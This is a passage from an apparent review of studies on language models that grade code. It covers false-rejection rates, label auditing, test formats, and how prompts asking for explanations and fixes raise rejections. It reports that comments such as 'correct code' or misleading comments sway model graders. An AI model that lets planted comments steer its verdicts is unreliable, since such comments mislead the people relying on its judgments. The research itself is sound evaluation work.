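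Adjudication then removed most of the remaining apparent false rejections. Farrag collected 406 corrected programs that the graders had written when they rejected audited "correct" code with the Full prompt. After adjudication, 285 of these rejections (70%) proved to be of defective programs, and the other 121 were of programs that still counted as correct. The final rate is 5.9%, or 8.7% if programs that fail only at a numeric limit count as correct.

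### Did the search favour the graders?

Farrag looked hardest for defects in programs that a grader had rejected. Every defect found there turns a false rejection into a justified one, so this search could only make the graders look better. A similar procedure in medicine, called discrepancy analysis, retests only the patients on whom two tests disagree. According to the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, researchers typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates.

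Farrag accepts that undiscovered defects in accepted programs could make the adjudicated rate too low, and therefore keeps 16.0% as the main result and presents 5.9% as a check on how much the labels matter. There is some evidence of such defects. One of the 79 faulty programs was a Java translation that every grader had accepted with the Full prompt, and Farrag found the defect only by trying an input that had broken another program.

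The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, though, because discrepancy analysis settles disagreements with another imperfect test, whereas Farrag settled them with specific inputs on which the program gives a wrong answer. Anyone can check this by running the program. People may still disagree about whether the requirement allows such an input, and Farrag decided that after seeing the results.

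Hidden defects in accepted programs would also have only a small effect on the rate. About 260 of the audited reference solutions were never rejected by any grader with any of the three original prompts. If 50 of these were faulty, removing them would raise the adjudicated rate from 5.9% to about 6.9%. Programs with ambiguous requirements stayed in the set as correct, which could make the rate too high, because some of the remaining "false" rejections may be reasonable readings of an unclear task.

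With the Full prompt, the six graders gave 474 verdicts on the 79 defective reference solutions, and about 285 were rejections. They therefore accepted defective solutions roughly 40% of the time, compared with 0.8% for programs with planted bugs. Many of the defects were obscure. The true share of false acceptances could be even higher, because Farrag found most of the defects by looking at programs that a grader had rejected, and so was likely to miss those that every grader accepted.

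## Does the way test cases are written and shown change the verdict?

An evaluation of graders can use test cases in three ways. The requirement usually includes a few examples for the grader to read, and a badly written one can make the grader reject a correct program. Hidden tests, which the grader doesn't see, determine whether the program counts as correct, so a badly written one can mislabel the program whatever the grader answers. Some researchers also run the program and show the grader the results before asking for a verdict.

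### What the examples add to the requirement

An MBPP task is usually one sentence and three assertions, and the sentence alone is often too little to judge a program by. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), who introduced the benchmark in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, include a task that asks for the smallest missing element in a sorted array. Two of its assertions, shortened, are:

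```python
assert smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 6, 9], 0, 4) == 3
assert smallest_missing([1, 2, 3, 4, 6], 0, 4) == 0
```

The assertions supply the function's name and show that it takes two more arguments after the list. These seem to be the first and last positions to search, counting from 0. The assertions also show that the answer is a single number and that the missing numbers can include 0. The answer for the second list is therefore 0, although someone who had read only the sentence might well pick 5, the gap between 4 and 6. This program satisfies both assertions:

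```python
def smallest_missing(items, first, last):
    for i in range(first, last + 1):
        if items[i] != i:
            return i
    return last + 1
```

A grader that had only the sentence could object that the program takes two unexplained arguments, or that it returns 0 where it should return 5. Both objections would be reasonable, but the evaluation would count either as a false rejection.

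Rounding can cause the same trouble. Austin and colleagues found tasks whose solutions drop the decimal part of the result and whose tests expect a whole number. A program that returns 7 instead of 7.5 looks wrong unless an example shows that 7 is expected.

Austin and colleagues edited part of the benchmark by hand to remove such problems. They compared 100 tasks before and after editing, which had changed the text of 56 and the tests of 30. The share that their largest model could solve rose from 63% to 79%. They also varied how many assertions the prompt included when the model wrote a program. The model solved 43.2% of the tasks when given only the function's name, 55.2% with one assertion and 58.4% with three. Most of the gain came from the first assertion, as one would expect if its main use is to show the arguments and the kind of answer. But these results are for a 2021 model writing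 programs, and graders may use examples differently.

The graders in Jin and Chen's 2026 study did have this information. Farrag found that for all 91 MBPP tasks in their dataset, the requirement contains the same assertions as the hidden tests. An unknown function name or argument order therefore can't be why GPT-4o rejected so many of the MBPP solutions.

Sometimes an example contradicts the requirement, as in the MBPP task about factorials. Farrag also found two HumanEval tasks whose printed example conflicts with the value the benchmark's tests expect. Verdicts on such tasks are weak evidence of how well a grader reads code.

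### Doctests, assertions and printed text

HumanEval and MBPP present their examples differently. Austin and colleagues point out that HumanEval's examples vary in number and layout, much like the documentation in professional software, while MBPP always has three assertions. A common alternative to the assertion is the doctest, which imitates a session at a Python prompt. Gu and colleagues used it for their exercise about strings of equal length:

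```
>>> same_length(["a", "bb", "ccc"])
False
```

Programming contests often use plain text instead:

```
Input:  a bb ccc
Output: False
```

These formats test slightly different things. An assertion compares values, and Python treats 1 as equal to True, so a program that returns 1 passes an assertion that expects True. A doctest compares the printed form of the result, so the same program fails a doctest that expects True. A plain-text test checks only what the program prints, so it can't distinguish the number 3 from the string "3", though an assertion or a doctest can.

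The rule that 1 equals True can also hide a bug from a reader who forgets it. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch, or set of code changes, that a coding agent wrote for Django, a framework for building websites. The patch was supposed to reject every value except True and False, so it checked whether the value was in the pair `(True, False)`. The number 1 passed this check, and a hidden test failed.

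Converting a task from one format to another can add some details and leave others open. *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022) describes turning MBPP's sentences into function headers with descriptions underneath, using the function names in the tests. One header is for a function that takes a list and two whole numbers and returns a whole number. According to the description, the function should return the sum of the numbers within a range given by two indices. The header makes the types explicit, but neither it nor the description specifies whether the sum includes the number at the second index, which a single assertion could settle.

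### When hidden tests give the wrong label

The MBPP tests that Jin and Chen released contained assertions that never ran. For the task about missing numbers, a test of this kind would look like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([0, 1, 2, 6, 9], 0, 4) == 3
    assert candidate([1, 2, 3, 4, 6], 0, 4) == 0

check(smallest_missing)
```

The first three lines define a function called `check`, and Python runs the assertions inside it only when the last line calls the function. The released MBPP tests had no such call, so every program that loaded without an error passed. Farrag found that all 533 copies of the reference solutions passed, along with 252 of the 533 buggy programs. With the call added, 507 of the reference copies and none of the buggy programs passed.

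The 26 failures among the reference copies are odd, because Austin and colleagues had checked that all their reference code passed its tests under Python 3.6. A newer Python version or a later change to the dataset could explain the failures.

The missing call didn't affect Jin and Chen's scores for their graders, because they took each label from the program's place in the dataset, not from a test run. Running a dummy program, as Crupi and colleagues did for CoderEval, would have revealed the problem, because a function that does nothing would also have passed.

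HumanEval and QuixBugs do call their tests, but some of the tests are too weak to catch the bugs. Twelve of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs and 35 of the 40 buggy QuixBugs programs passed the released tests. The hidden check was empty for 34 of the QuixBugs tasks.

Other tests are too strict, especially with decimals. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so two correct calculations can differ in the last digits:

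```python
0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3                # False
math.isclose(0.1 + 0.2, 0.3)    # True
```

The second comparison allows a small tolerance. Farrag describes a QuixBugs test that checked for an exact value, although the requirement allowed a tolerance. A grader's corrected program returned a different value within that tolerance, so it failed a test it should have passed. When Austin and colleagues edited MBPP, they corrected some exact comparisons of decimals. They also made some tests compare sets instead of lists, because the order of the results didn't matter.

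Spacing is a further problem when programs print their answers. In the Java exercise that ends with "Boom!", a test could compare the student's output with a stored text, character by character. A program that printed the odd numbers on one line would then fail if the stored text had them on separate lines, and so would a program that left a stray space at the end of a line. Ignoring spacing would solve this, but would be a mistake in an exercise about drawing a pattern with spaces.

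In larger software, tests can depend on details that a programmer has no reason to reproduce. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of models that review patches, mentions a test that a checking agent judged too closely tied to an internal function signature in the official fix. A correct patch with a different internal design could fail such a test.

Unlike weak tests, which inflate the false-rejection rate, tests that are too strict inflate the false-acceptance rate, because they label correct programs as wrong.

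### Showing the grader the results of a run

Farrag ran the requirement's examples on each program and inserted the results into the Full prompt, which was otherwise unchanged. For each example, the grader saw the returned value, the expected value and whether they matched. An entry might have looked like this:

```
smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 6, 9], 0, 4)
returned: 3    expected: 3    match: yes
```

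When graders were given the results, the false-rejection rate on the audited labels fell from 16.0% to 14.4%. Comparing each grader's two verdicts on the same program gives a fall of 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7). Among verdicts on correct programs, 96 rejections became acceptances and 57 acceptances became rejections. The rate fell for five of the six graders and rose slightly for GPT-6 Luna. The overall rate was still higher than the 10.6% that the same graders had with the Direct prompt and no results.

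On the adjudicated labels, the fall was only 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 0.5. This suggests that much of the apparent improvement was not real. On the audited labels, a net 39 verdicts moved towards acceptance, but about 30 of these were for programs that Farrag later found to be defective. A list of matching examples seems to have led graders to drop some justified objections.

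The results also helped slightly with buggy programs. Graders switched from accepting to rejecting 22 times and the other way 5 times, which lowered the false-acceptance rate by half a percentage point.

The effects are probably small partly because the examples cover only a few ordinary inputs. When Farrag compared programs that graders had rejected with the graders' corrected versions, the two often differed on inputs that the examples don't cover, such as very large integers, negative numbers or lists with repeated values. Test results can also hide a defect when the example contains the same error. In the factorial task, the faulty program returns the wrong answer given in the example, so the grader would see a match.

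Two stronger models that Farrag tested separately didn't benefit. Claude Opus 5.5's false-rejection rate rose by 2.4 points when it was given the results. Some of those answers came through different software, and without them the rise was 1.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The rate for Qwen 3.7 Plus didn't change.

Farrag's first attempts at presenting the results contained serious errors. In a pilot, the evidence wrongly showed that no HumanEval program could load, because a function name was wrong. Farrag fixed this before the main run, but after a later review, a check of all 1,036 programs found discrepancies in the evidence for 389. Of these, 320 were Java programs, for which the graders had received a single summary line instead of a result for each example. Other discrepancies included missing examples, wrong assessments and calls that didn't appear in the requirement.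 Farrag corrected the evidence and repeated the affected requests. For the 647 programs whose evidence had been right from the start, the false-rejection rate fell by 1.9 points, so the overall fall doesn't depend on the repeated requests.

### Why official test results had a larger effect

Guo and colleagues found a much larger effect in code review. They tested six models on coding agents' attempts to fix reported problems in open-source software. The models saw either organised but unchecked notes about a submission or whether it had passed the project's official tests. Each model could accept, reject or answer "uncertain", and the majority of five votes decided the verdict. The table gives the results for 122 submissions, of which 32 were correct.

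| Model | Correct rejected, with notes | Correct rejected, with test results | Defective rejected, with notes | Defective rejected, with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 75% | 0% | 70% | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 66% | 9% | 69% | 96% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 44% | 47% | 43% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 0% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 0% | 69% | 100% |

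The test results in this experiment came as two sentences, each stating whether one group of official tests had passed. The same tests determined the labels, and the prompt included an instruction to treat the results as decisive, so a model could score 100% without understanding the code. Guo and colleagues therefore present the models' scores as an upper bound on what reviewers could do with a reliable check.

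Qwen-2.5 72B rejected slightly more correct submissions with the test results than without them. The evidence it received also included unchecked warnings about possible missing requirements or broad changes. Guo and colleagues had chosen whether to include these warnings for each model based on its results on 32 other submissions. The only models that rejected any correct submissions were the two that received the warnings. The warnings may have contributed to these errors, but the models weren't assigned to the two versions at random.

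Llama-3.1 8B sometimes misread the test results. On a separate set of 61 correct patches, it rejected 10. In the rejections that Guo and colleagues audited, it wrote that the tests had failed but cited a line showing that they had passed. One such line began "Official FAIL_TO_PASS execution passed", where "FAIL_TO_PASS" refers to tests that failed before the fix and should pass after it. Guo and colleagues think the model confused the test result with the issue's description of the original failure. The word "FAIL" in the label may also have contributed. GPT-4.1 accepted all 61 patches with the test results, but only 7 with the unchecked notes.

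By contrast, Farrag reports that Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?*, found no significant effect when they only told two models that all tests had passed. Guo and colleagues' instruction to treat the results as decisive is a more likely explanation for the difference than the amount of detail, because their evidence was hardly more detailed. Their baseline also left more room for improvement, because the unchecked notes had led GPT-4.1 to reject 62% of the correct submissions.

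Giving little weight to a passed test is sometimes reasonable. Guo and colleagues also had a model write new tests from the issue descriptions, and kept a test only if it failed on the unpatched software. Submissions that failed such a test were defective 82% of the time, but those that passed were correct only 30% of the time. About 26% of all submissions in that experiment were correct, so a pass seems to have added little information.

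### How to isolate the effect of format

Each of these comparisons changes more than the format of the test cases. Farrag gave the grader information it otherwise lacked, and Guo and colleagues replaced one kind of evidence with another. HumanEval and MBPP differ in much more than format.

Several studies suggest that format matters, though. Moon, Hwang and colleagues found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that variable names, comments and other superficial features can bias graders even when the code does the same thing. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) found that all 26 models it tested were sensitive to changes such as renamed variables and misleading comments. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that code graders' decisions are sensitive to task format and prompt design. A difference in presentation may also explain why GPT-4o's HumanEval results differ so much between Jin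 and Chen's two papers.

A controlled study could show a grader the same program and the same examples in four renderings:

```
Doctest:     >>> smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 6, 9], 0, 4)
             3
Assertion:   assert smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 6, 9], 0, 4) == 3
Plain text:  Input: [0, 1, 2, 6, 9], 0, 4    Output: 3
Sentence:    Given the list [0, 1, 2, 6, 9] and the numbers 0 and 4,
             the function returns 3.
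```

All four prompts should include the function's name, argument types and return type. Otherwise, the doctest and the assertion would give the grader more information than the other two, and the study would again fail to separate the effects of format and content. A fifth version with no examples would show how much examples help in any format. A paired design would show whether a format simply makes graders more lenient.

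The study should also send one version twice, because graders sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt. In Farrag's study, 3,341 requests ran twice by accident, and the verdict changed in 88 of them (2.6%). If switching from doctests to assertions changes no more verdicts than sending the doctest version again, there is no sign that the format matters. Farrag's comparison used 424 correct programs and six graders, and its estimate had an interval of just over one point on either side. A study of that size should usually detect a two-point difference between formats.

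## What reasons do models give for rejecting correct code?

When models reject correct code, the reason they give is usually that it produces wrong answers, and rarely its style or speed. Jin and Chen collected 4,190 explanations that five models gave for rejecting reference solutions, and sorted them into 12 categories by main objection.

A small example shows how the four largest categories differ. This program counts the words in a list that have more than `n` letters:

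```python
def count_long(words, n):
    count = 0
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > n:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

The table gives each category's share of the explanations, along with an invented objection to this program.

| Category | Share | Invented objection |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The counting logic is wrong and will miss some words. |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The function should count a repeated word only once. |
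| Boundary error | 13.2% | The comparison should be `>=`, to include words with exactly `n` letters. |
| Misread requirement | 11.7% | The function should return the long words, but it returns a number. |

The first objection doesn't include an input on which the program fails. Jin and Chen found that claimed logic errors, the largest category for all five models, often lacked one too. The remaining 13% of explanations include predictions of crashes that wouldn't happen, worries about inputs the task never mentions, and complaints about speed or style.

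These shares are approximate. Jin and Chen don't report who or what sorted the explanations. Based on their published error rates, about three-quarters of the rejections were of MBPP solutions. The dataset repeats these solutions, so a few disputed tasks could have a large effect on the shares.

### What caused the mistakes

Jin and Chen categorised what models claimed, which doesn't always show how the models went wrong. Crupi and colleagues looked for causes by sampling 15 false rejections from each of their eight models and reading the explanations alongside the code. The most common cause, at 33%, was hallucination, where the model criticised a statement that wasn't in the program or complained that the program lacked something it had. For example, a model might object that `count_long` skips the first word. In another 19%, the model misunderstood a statement that was there.

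Less often, a model objected to code it couldn't see, such as part of Java's standard library, or marked a program down for being inefficient. A few of the rejections were justified, because the program was wrong but had passed weak tests. These results pool all eight models, including small ones that judged code little better than chance, so the mix of reasons for GPT-4 Turbo may differ.

Mahmud found that models reviewing hardware designs also misapplied the rules of Verilog, the language the designs were written in. One correct design shifts a 4-bit number to the left, which adds zeros on the right and can make the number longer. The design stores the result in an 8-bit variable, so Verilog does the calculation with eight bits and loses nothing. But Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted with 98% confidence that Verilog would cut the result off at four bits.

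Models also invented rules, such as when an output should appear or how a design should reset. Some rejected constructs that are legal in SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. Mahmud classified all 86 false rejections by five of the models. Of these, 38 concerned bit widths, state encodings and similar details, 30 relied on invented rules about timing and resets, and 15 objected to legal constructs or other technicalities. In the other three, the model contradicted itself. GPT-4.1 mini made 61 of the 86.

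### Some of the objections were right

Jin and Chen's classification has no obvious category for justified objections. If a grader had pointed out that the MBPP factorial program returns 6 for an input of 7, the explanation would probably have been classified as "logic error".

The 26 reference solutions that failed Farrag's stronger tests appear in 64 of Jin and Chen's pairs. Five models judged each pair with two prompts that asked for reasons, so these solutions can account for at most 640 of the 4,190 explanations, or 15%. The share of justified objections could be higher, because Farrag later found defects in other solutions too.

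A much larger share of the newer models' apparent errors was justified. Of the 135 audited reference solutions that Farrag's graders had rejected with the Full prompt, 77 were defective, often in a way that a grader had identified, and 29 had unclear requirements. Farrag found no defect in 23 and left the classification of the other six unchanged.

### Does acceptance reflect understanding?

A grader can also accept a correct program without understanding it. The accepted programs that Crupi and colleagues rewrote, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, offer some evidence of how often this happens. Each program got the first suitable change from a list:

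1. Replace a "for" loop with a "while" loop, or the reverse.
2. Swap the two branches of an "if" statement.
3. Swap two statements whose order doesn't matter.
4. Reverse the meaning of a true-or-false variable throughout.
5. Rename a variable to `var`.
6. Add a statement that does nothing useful.

The first change would turn `count_long` into this:

```python
def count_long(words, n):
    count = 0
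    i = 0
    while i < len(words):
        if len(words[i]) > n:
            count = count + 1
        i = i + 1
    return count
```

GPT-3.5 accepted only 54% of the rewritten Java programs and 46% of the rewritten Python programs. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 79% and 64%, compared with 72% and 46% of all correct programs. It was only 7 points more likely to accept a Java program, and 18 points more likely to accept a Python one, when it had already accepted the original. If its verdicts had depended only on what the programs do, it would have accepted nearly all the rewrites.

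The rewrites may have made some programs look worse, since almost a fifth of the Java versions contained a useless statement. They also don't support a comparison between the languages, because a loop was replaced in a quarter of the Java programs but only 3% of the Python ones.

GPT-4 Turbo rejected at least 88% of the versions with planted bugs in Java and 97% in Python, compared with 21% and 36% of the harmless rewrites. It was far more sensitive to changes that affected the result, which suggests some understanding of the code. GPT-3.5 also caught most of the bugs, but it rejected about half of the harmless rewrites.

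### Comments and names that sway graders

Moon and colleagues tested six superficial features on human-written solutions to beginners' programming contests. They used 200 correct and 200 wrong programs in each of five programming languages, and removed all existing comments. They prompted the models to reason step by step about whether the code did the task. The table gives GPT-4o's results for Python.

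| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

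The misleading comments had the largest effect. In Java, they lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs by 26.7 points. One example from Moon and colleagues is the comment "Make an empty tuple" in a program that calculates the greatest common divisor of several distances. A human reviewer might reasonably object to such a comment, but the prompt asked only whether the code did the task.

Most of these changes made GPT-4o either more lenient or stricter with both correct and wrong programs. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs was 48 points for the original programs and stayed between 43 and 51 points after every change. Adding the "correct code" comment would look like an improvement in a test that used only known-good code, even though it made GPT-4o slightly worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

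That comment had a larger effect on other models. With it, Llama-3.1-70B accepted 83% of correct Python programs, up from 49%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 83%, up from 64%. Averaged over models and languages, the misleading comments changed accuracy by 15.3 points, up or down, compared with 5.6 points for the beginner comment, 4.3 for the random names and 3.1 for the unused function.

Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect across models. With eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of the correct Python programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the wrong ones, up from 37%.

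Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging. This reduced the effect of the misleading comments on correct programs from 11 points to 3. However, Gemini then rejected far more good code, accepting only 64% of the correct programs that had no misleading features.

### How accurate are explanations of real bugs?

When a model rightly rejects a buggy program, its explanation can still be wrong. In Jin and Chen's study, 38% to 75% of explanations matched the bug, depending on the model and benchmark. The share was 94% in Mahmud's study and 99.5% in Farrag's.

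Different scoring rules account for part of this gap. Jin and Chen had a label for the type of each bug, such as missing logic, excess logic or a wrong value, and GPT-4o checked whether the explanation fitted the label. One of their examples is a program that should count the digits in a number. This is a reconstruction:

```python
def count_digits(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 12:
        n = n // 10
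        count = count + 1
    return count
```

Each pass of the loop removes the number's last digit, and the loop should stop at 0 instead of 12. The label for this bug was "value misuse". The model's explanation included the faulty condition and the correct stopping value, so a programmer could have fixed the bug from it. But the explanation counted as a mismatch because it described the problem as missing logic.

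This explanation would probably have counted as correct under Farrag's rule. Farrag's judges, which were also language models, saw which lines differed between the buggy and correct programs and decided whether an explanation pointed to that change. Mahmud's judges accepted an explanation if it at least partly identified the real defect.

Jin and Chen also checked whether explanations described the bug's effect, such as a wrong output or an endless loop. The descriptions matched more than 90% of the time, but a matching description could still contain errors. The explanation of the digit counter correctly described the program stopping too early for 12345, but wrongly described the same problem for 11223305 and 4123459. In the reconstruction, neither number ever becomes 12, so the program would run forever.

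The scoring rules may not explain the whole gap. Farrag tested newer models than Jin and Chen did, and Mahmud tested a different kind of code. None of the three studies scored the same explanations under both kinds of rule.

One weak model also lowers Mahmud's average. Llama 3.3 70B named the real defect in only 56% of its correct rejections, while the other 11 models together did so in 97%. Stronger models also sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. One design should have changed only in step with its clock, but its reset could take effect at any moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the design because of a construct that SystemVerilog allows, and neither mentioned the reset.

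All three studies used language models to score the explanations. Mahmud's two judges favoured explanations from their own model families by up to nine points, so a third model settled disagreements. A person then checked the 50 explanations labelled as false claims and confirmed 48 of the labels. Farrag's judges correctly classified 30 genuine explanations and 30 altered to blame an unchanged line, but Farrag didn't compare their scores with human scores.

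### Verdicts that contradict their explanations

Sometimes a model's explanation doesn't support its verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare each verdict with its explanation, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, and 93% of them were rejections whose explanations favoured the program. Of the 147 contradictions in Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, 88% were acceptances whose explanations described a defect.

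Contradictions explain only a small part of GPT-4o's false rejections. It judged 1,474 programs twice each with the two prompts that asked for reasons, and contradicted itself in about 2% of its answers. Even if every program it rejected with a favourable explanation was correct, these would make up only about 5% of its roughly 1,100 false rejections.

Mahmud found that 15 of 2,736 answers contradicted themselves, all in response to a prompt that asked for the verdict before the reason. In one, GPT-4.1 mini called a correct design buggy, worked through its logic and then wrote, "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect. The code is correct." The answer still counted as a false rejection because the model had already given its verdict.

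## Does asking for an explanation or a fix raise false rejections?

When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain its verdict and correct the code, it rejected two to three times as many correct HumanEval and MBPP programs as when they asked for a verdict alone. The same request also makes newer models stricter, but much less so, and some of their extra rejections are justified.

### The three prompts

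For each program, Jin and Chen gave the model the role of a senior software engineer specialising in code review, then supplied the requirement and the code. This is a condensed version of their Full prompt:

```
Requirement: {requirement}
Code: {code}

Step 1. Ignore indentation errors and missing type hints.
        Does the code satisfy the requirement? YES or NO only.
Step 2. If NO, say why. Cite specific lines, conditions or behaviours.
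Step 3. If NO, supply a corrected program.
```

The Direct prompt asks only for the verdict. Direct+Explain also asks for a brief explanation of why the code does or doesn't meet the requirement. In the Full prompt, steps 2 and 3 apply only after a NO, so a model that answers YES has nothing more to write.

Jin and Chen's scoring program took the first YES or NO anywhere in the response as the verdict. Farrag also tried a stricter rule requiring the verdict to be on its own line. The two rules disagreed on only 28 of 30,597 answers, so the choice between them hardly matters.

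All three prompts ask for the verdict first. A language model writes its answer in order, so it writes YES or NO before the explanation or the fix, and neither can inform the verdict. If the longer prompts change the verdict, the cause must be the extra instructions or private reasoning that the model does before its visible answer.

### What happened to GPT-4o and the other models

The table gives GPT-4o's error rates in Jin and Chen's 2026 study.

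| Prompt | HumanEval, correct rejected | HumanEval, buggy accepted | MBPP, correct rejected | MBPP, buggy accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 26.2% | 2.4% | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| Direct+Explain | 58.5% | 0% | 74.1% | 0% |
| Full | 73.2% | 0% | 87.9% | near 0% |

On HumanEval, GPT-4o caught 160 of the 164 buggy programs under Direct and all 164 under Full, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120. Buggy reference solutions mislabelled as correct can explain only a small part of that increase, since only 17 reference solutions failed Farrag's stronger tests.

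The prompts had had just as strong an effect on GPT-4o in Jin and Chen's 2025 study. It accepted 52.4% of the 164 HumanEval reference solutions with Direct, 22.0% with Direct+Explain and only 11.0% (18 solutions) with Full.

The other models in the 2026 study reacted less consistently. These are false-rejection rates averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs:

| Grader | Direct | Direct+Explain | Full |
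|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 45.6% | 37.1% | 61.9% |

All five models rejected more correct programs with Full than with Direct on all three benchmarks. Asking only for an explanation had no consistent effect. It raised false rejections in eight of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered them in six and made no difference in one. When asked to explain its answer, Mistral Small accepted more of the correct HumanEval programs, but it also accepted 14.6% of the buggy ones, up from 6.7%.

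Gemini's increase may not be real. Jin and Chen's paper contains a second set of results for the Full prompt, which was the starting point for a later experiment. In that set, Gemini rejected 25.0% of the correct programs on HumanEval, 30.1% on MBPP and 20.0% on QuixBugs, each slightly below its rate with the Direct prompt. GPT-4o's second set was within three percentage points of its first, so its increase is much more likely to be real.

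*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trade-off between finding bugs and inventing them in CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to critique code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then compared critiques of the altered programs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention the inserted bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to include an invented problem or a trivial complaint.

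Simple arithmetic shows why longer critiques carry this risk. Suppose that each claim about a correct program has a 5% chance of being a convincing but false accusation, and that the claims are independent. Then:

chance of at least one false accusation = 1 − 0.95^(number of claims)

If each claim a grader makes about correct code has an independent 5% chance of being a false accusation, four claims have about a 19% chance of including at least one. When a single accusation is enough for a rejection, a grader that looks for more problems will therefore reject more correct code, even if each claim is as reliable as before.

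McAleese and colleagues' system generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each for quality, added a bonus for every passage it criticised, and chose the one with the highest total. Raising the bonus produced more thorough critiques but also more false claims, and the researchers didn't know which setting was best for training ChatGPT. CriticGPT gave no pass or fail verdicts, so we can't tell from its results how many correct programs it would have rejected.

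### A smaller effect in newer models

Farrag gave the same three prompts to six newer models. On the audited labels, the models rejected 10.6% of correct programs with Direct, 14.0% with Direct+Explain and 16.0% with Full. When each model's verdicts are compared on the same programs, the rejection rate rises by 5.4 percentage points from Direct to Full (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). Asking for an explanation accounts for about 3.4 points of this rise, and asking for a fix accounts for the rest. GPT-6 Luna had the smallest rise, at 2.6 points, and Qwen 3.8 Flash had the largest, at 8.3.

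In Farrag's comparison, 158 verdicts on correct programs changed from YES with Direct to NO with Full, and only 22 changed from NO to YES. Graders sometimes change their verdicts when given the same prompt twice, but such random changes should go equally often in both directions.

Before the main run, Farrag had chosen five percentage points as the smallest increase in the false-rejection rate that would justify switching prompts. The interval on the audited labels includes five, so the increase could be above or below that threshold. On the adjudicated labels, the rate rose from 3.7% to 5.9%. That is an increase of 2.2 points, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.2, entirely below the threshold.

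The increase shrank because roughly two-thirds of the extra rejections were of programs that turned out to be defective. Switching to Full produced a net 136 more rejections of programs labelled correct when using the audited labels, but only about 46 more when using the adjudicated labels.

The graders rejected about 60% of the 79 defective reference solutions with the Full prompt, but Farrag's rates imply only about 40% with Direct. This comparison probably overstates the Full prompt's advantage, because its explanations helped Farrag find some of the defects. Still, the difference is large, and a test on planted bugs would not have shown it, because the graders caught about 99% of those with either prompt.

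The longer prompt therefore seems to make newer models look harder for faults and report more of them, both real and imaginary. GPT-4o may also have found some real faults this way, but not enough to justify rejecting 88% of the MBPP solutions.

### Why a similar ratio can cost much less

Dividing the Full rate by the Direct rate gives a similar result in both studies.

| Graders and labels | Direct | Full | Ratio | Increase in points |
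|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 1.45 | 18.8 |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 1.37 | 5.4 |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.51 | 5.4 |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | about 1.6 | 2.2 |

The number of extra false rejections depends on the starting rate as well as the ratio:

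increase = Direct rate × (ratio − 1)

If a teacher had 200 correct submissions, switching from Direct to Full would raise the number of students wrongly failed from 84 to 121 at Jin and Chen's average rates, and from about 7 to about 12 at Farrag's adjudicated rates. The proportional increase is slightly larger at Farrag's rates, but the switch would wrongly fail only about 4 more students, compared with 37 at Jin and Chen's.

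The two studies' average ratios are similar, but this could be partly luck and doesn't establish a general rule. Farrag didn't calculate confidence intervals for the ratios, and they varied widely between models. GPT-4o's ratio on HumanEval was 2.8, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's on MBPP was less than 1.1. Among Farrag's models on the audited labels, the ratio was about 2.7 for GLM 5.3 Flash and about 1.1 for GPT-6 Luna.

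A rejection is also less reliable when fewer submissions are wrong. At Farrag's adjudicated rates, if 10 out of 100 submissions are buggy, either prompt catches about 9.9 of them. Direct also rejects 3.3 correct programs and Full rejects 5.3, so about 25% of rejections are false with Direct and 35% with Full. If 30 out of 100 are buggy, the shares fall to 8% and 12%.

Asking for an explanation and a fix leads to more false rejections, but it also gives the reader a corrected program to try and an explanation, which almost always identified the planted bug in Farrag's study. Neither helps someone who needs only a pass or fail mark.

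### Does reasoning help if it comes first?

Jin and Chen were surprised by their results because earlier research had shown that models solve complex problems better when they reason step by step. An experiment by Mahmud on hardware designs suggests that the findings may be compatible, because reasoning helps if the model does it before giving its verdict.

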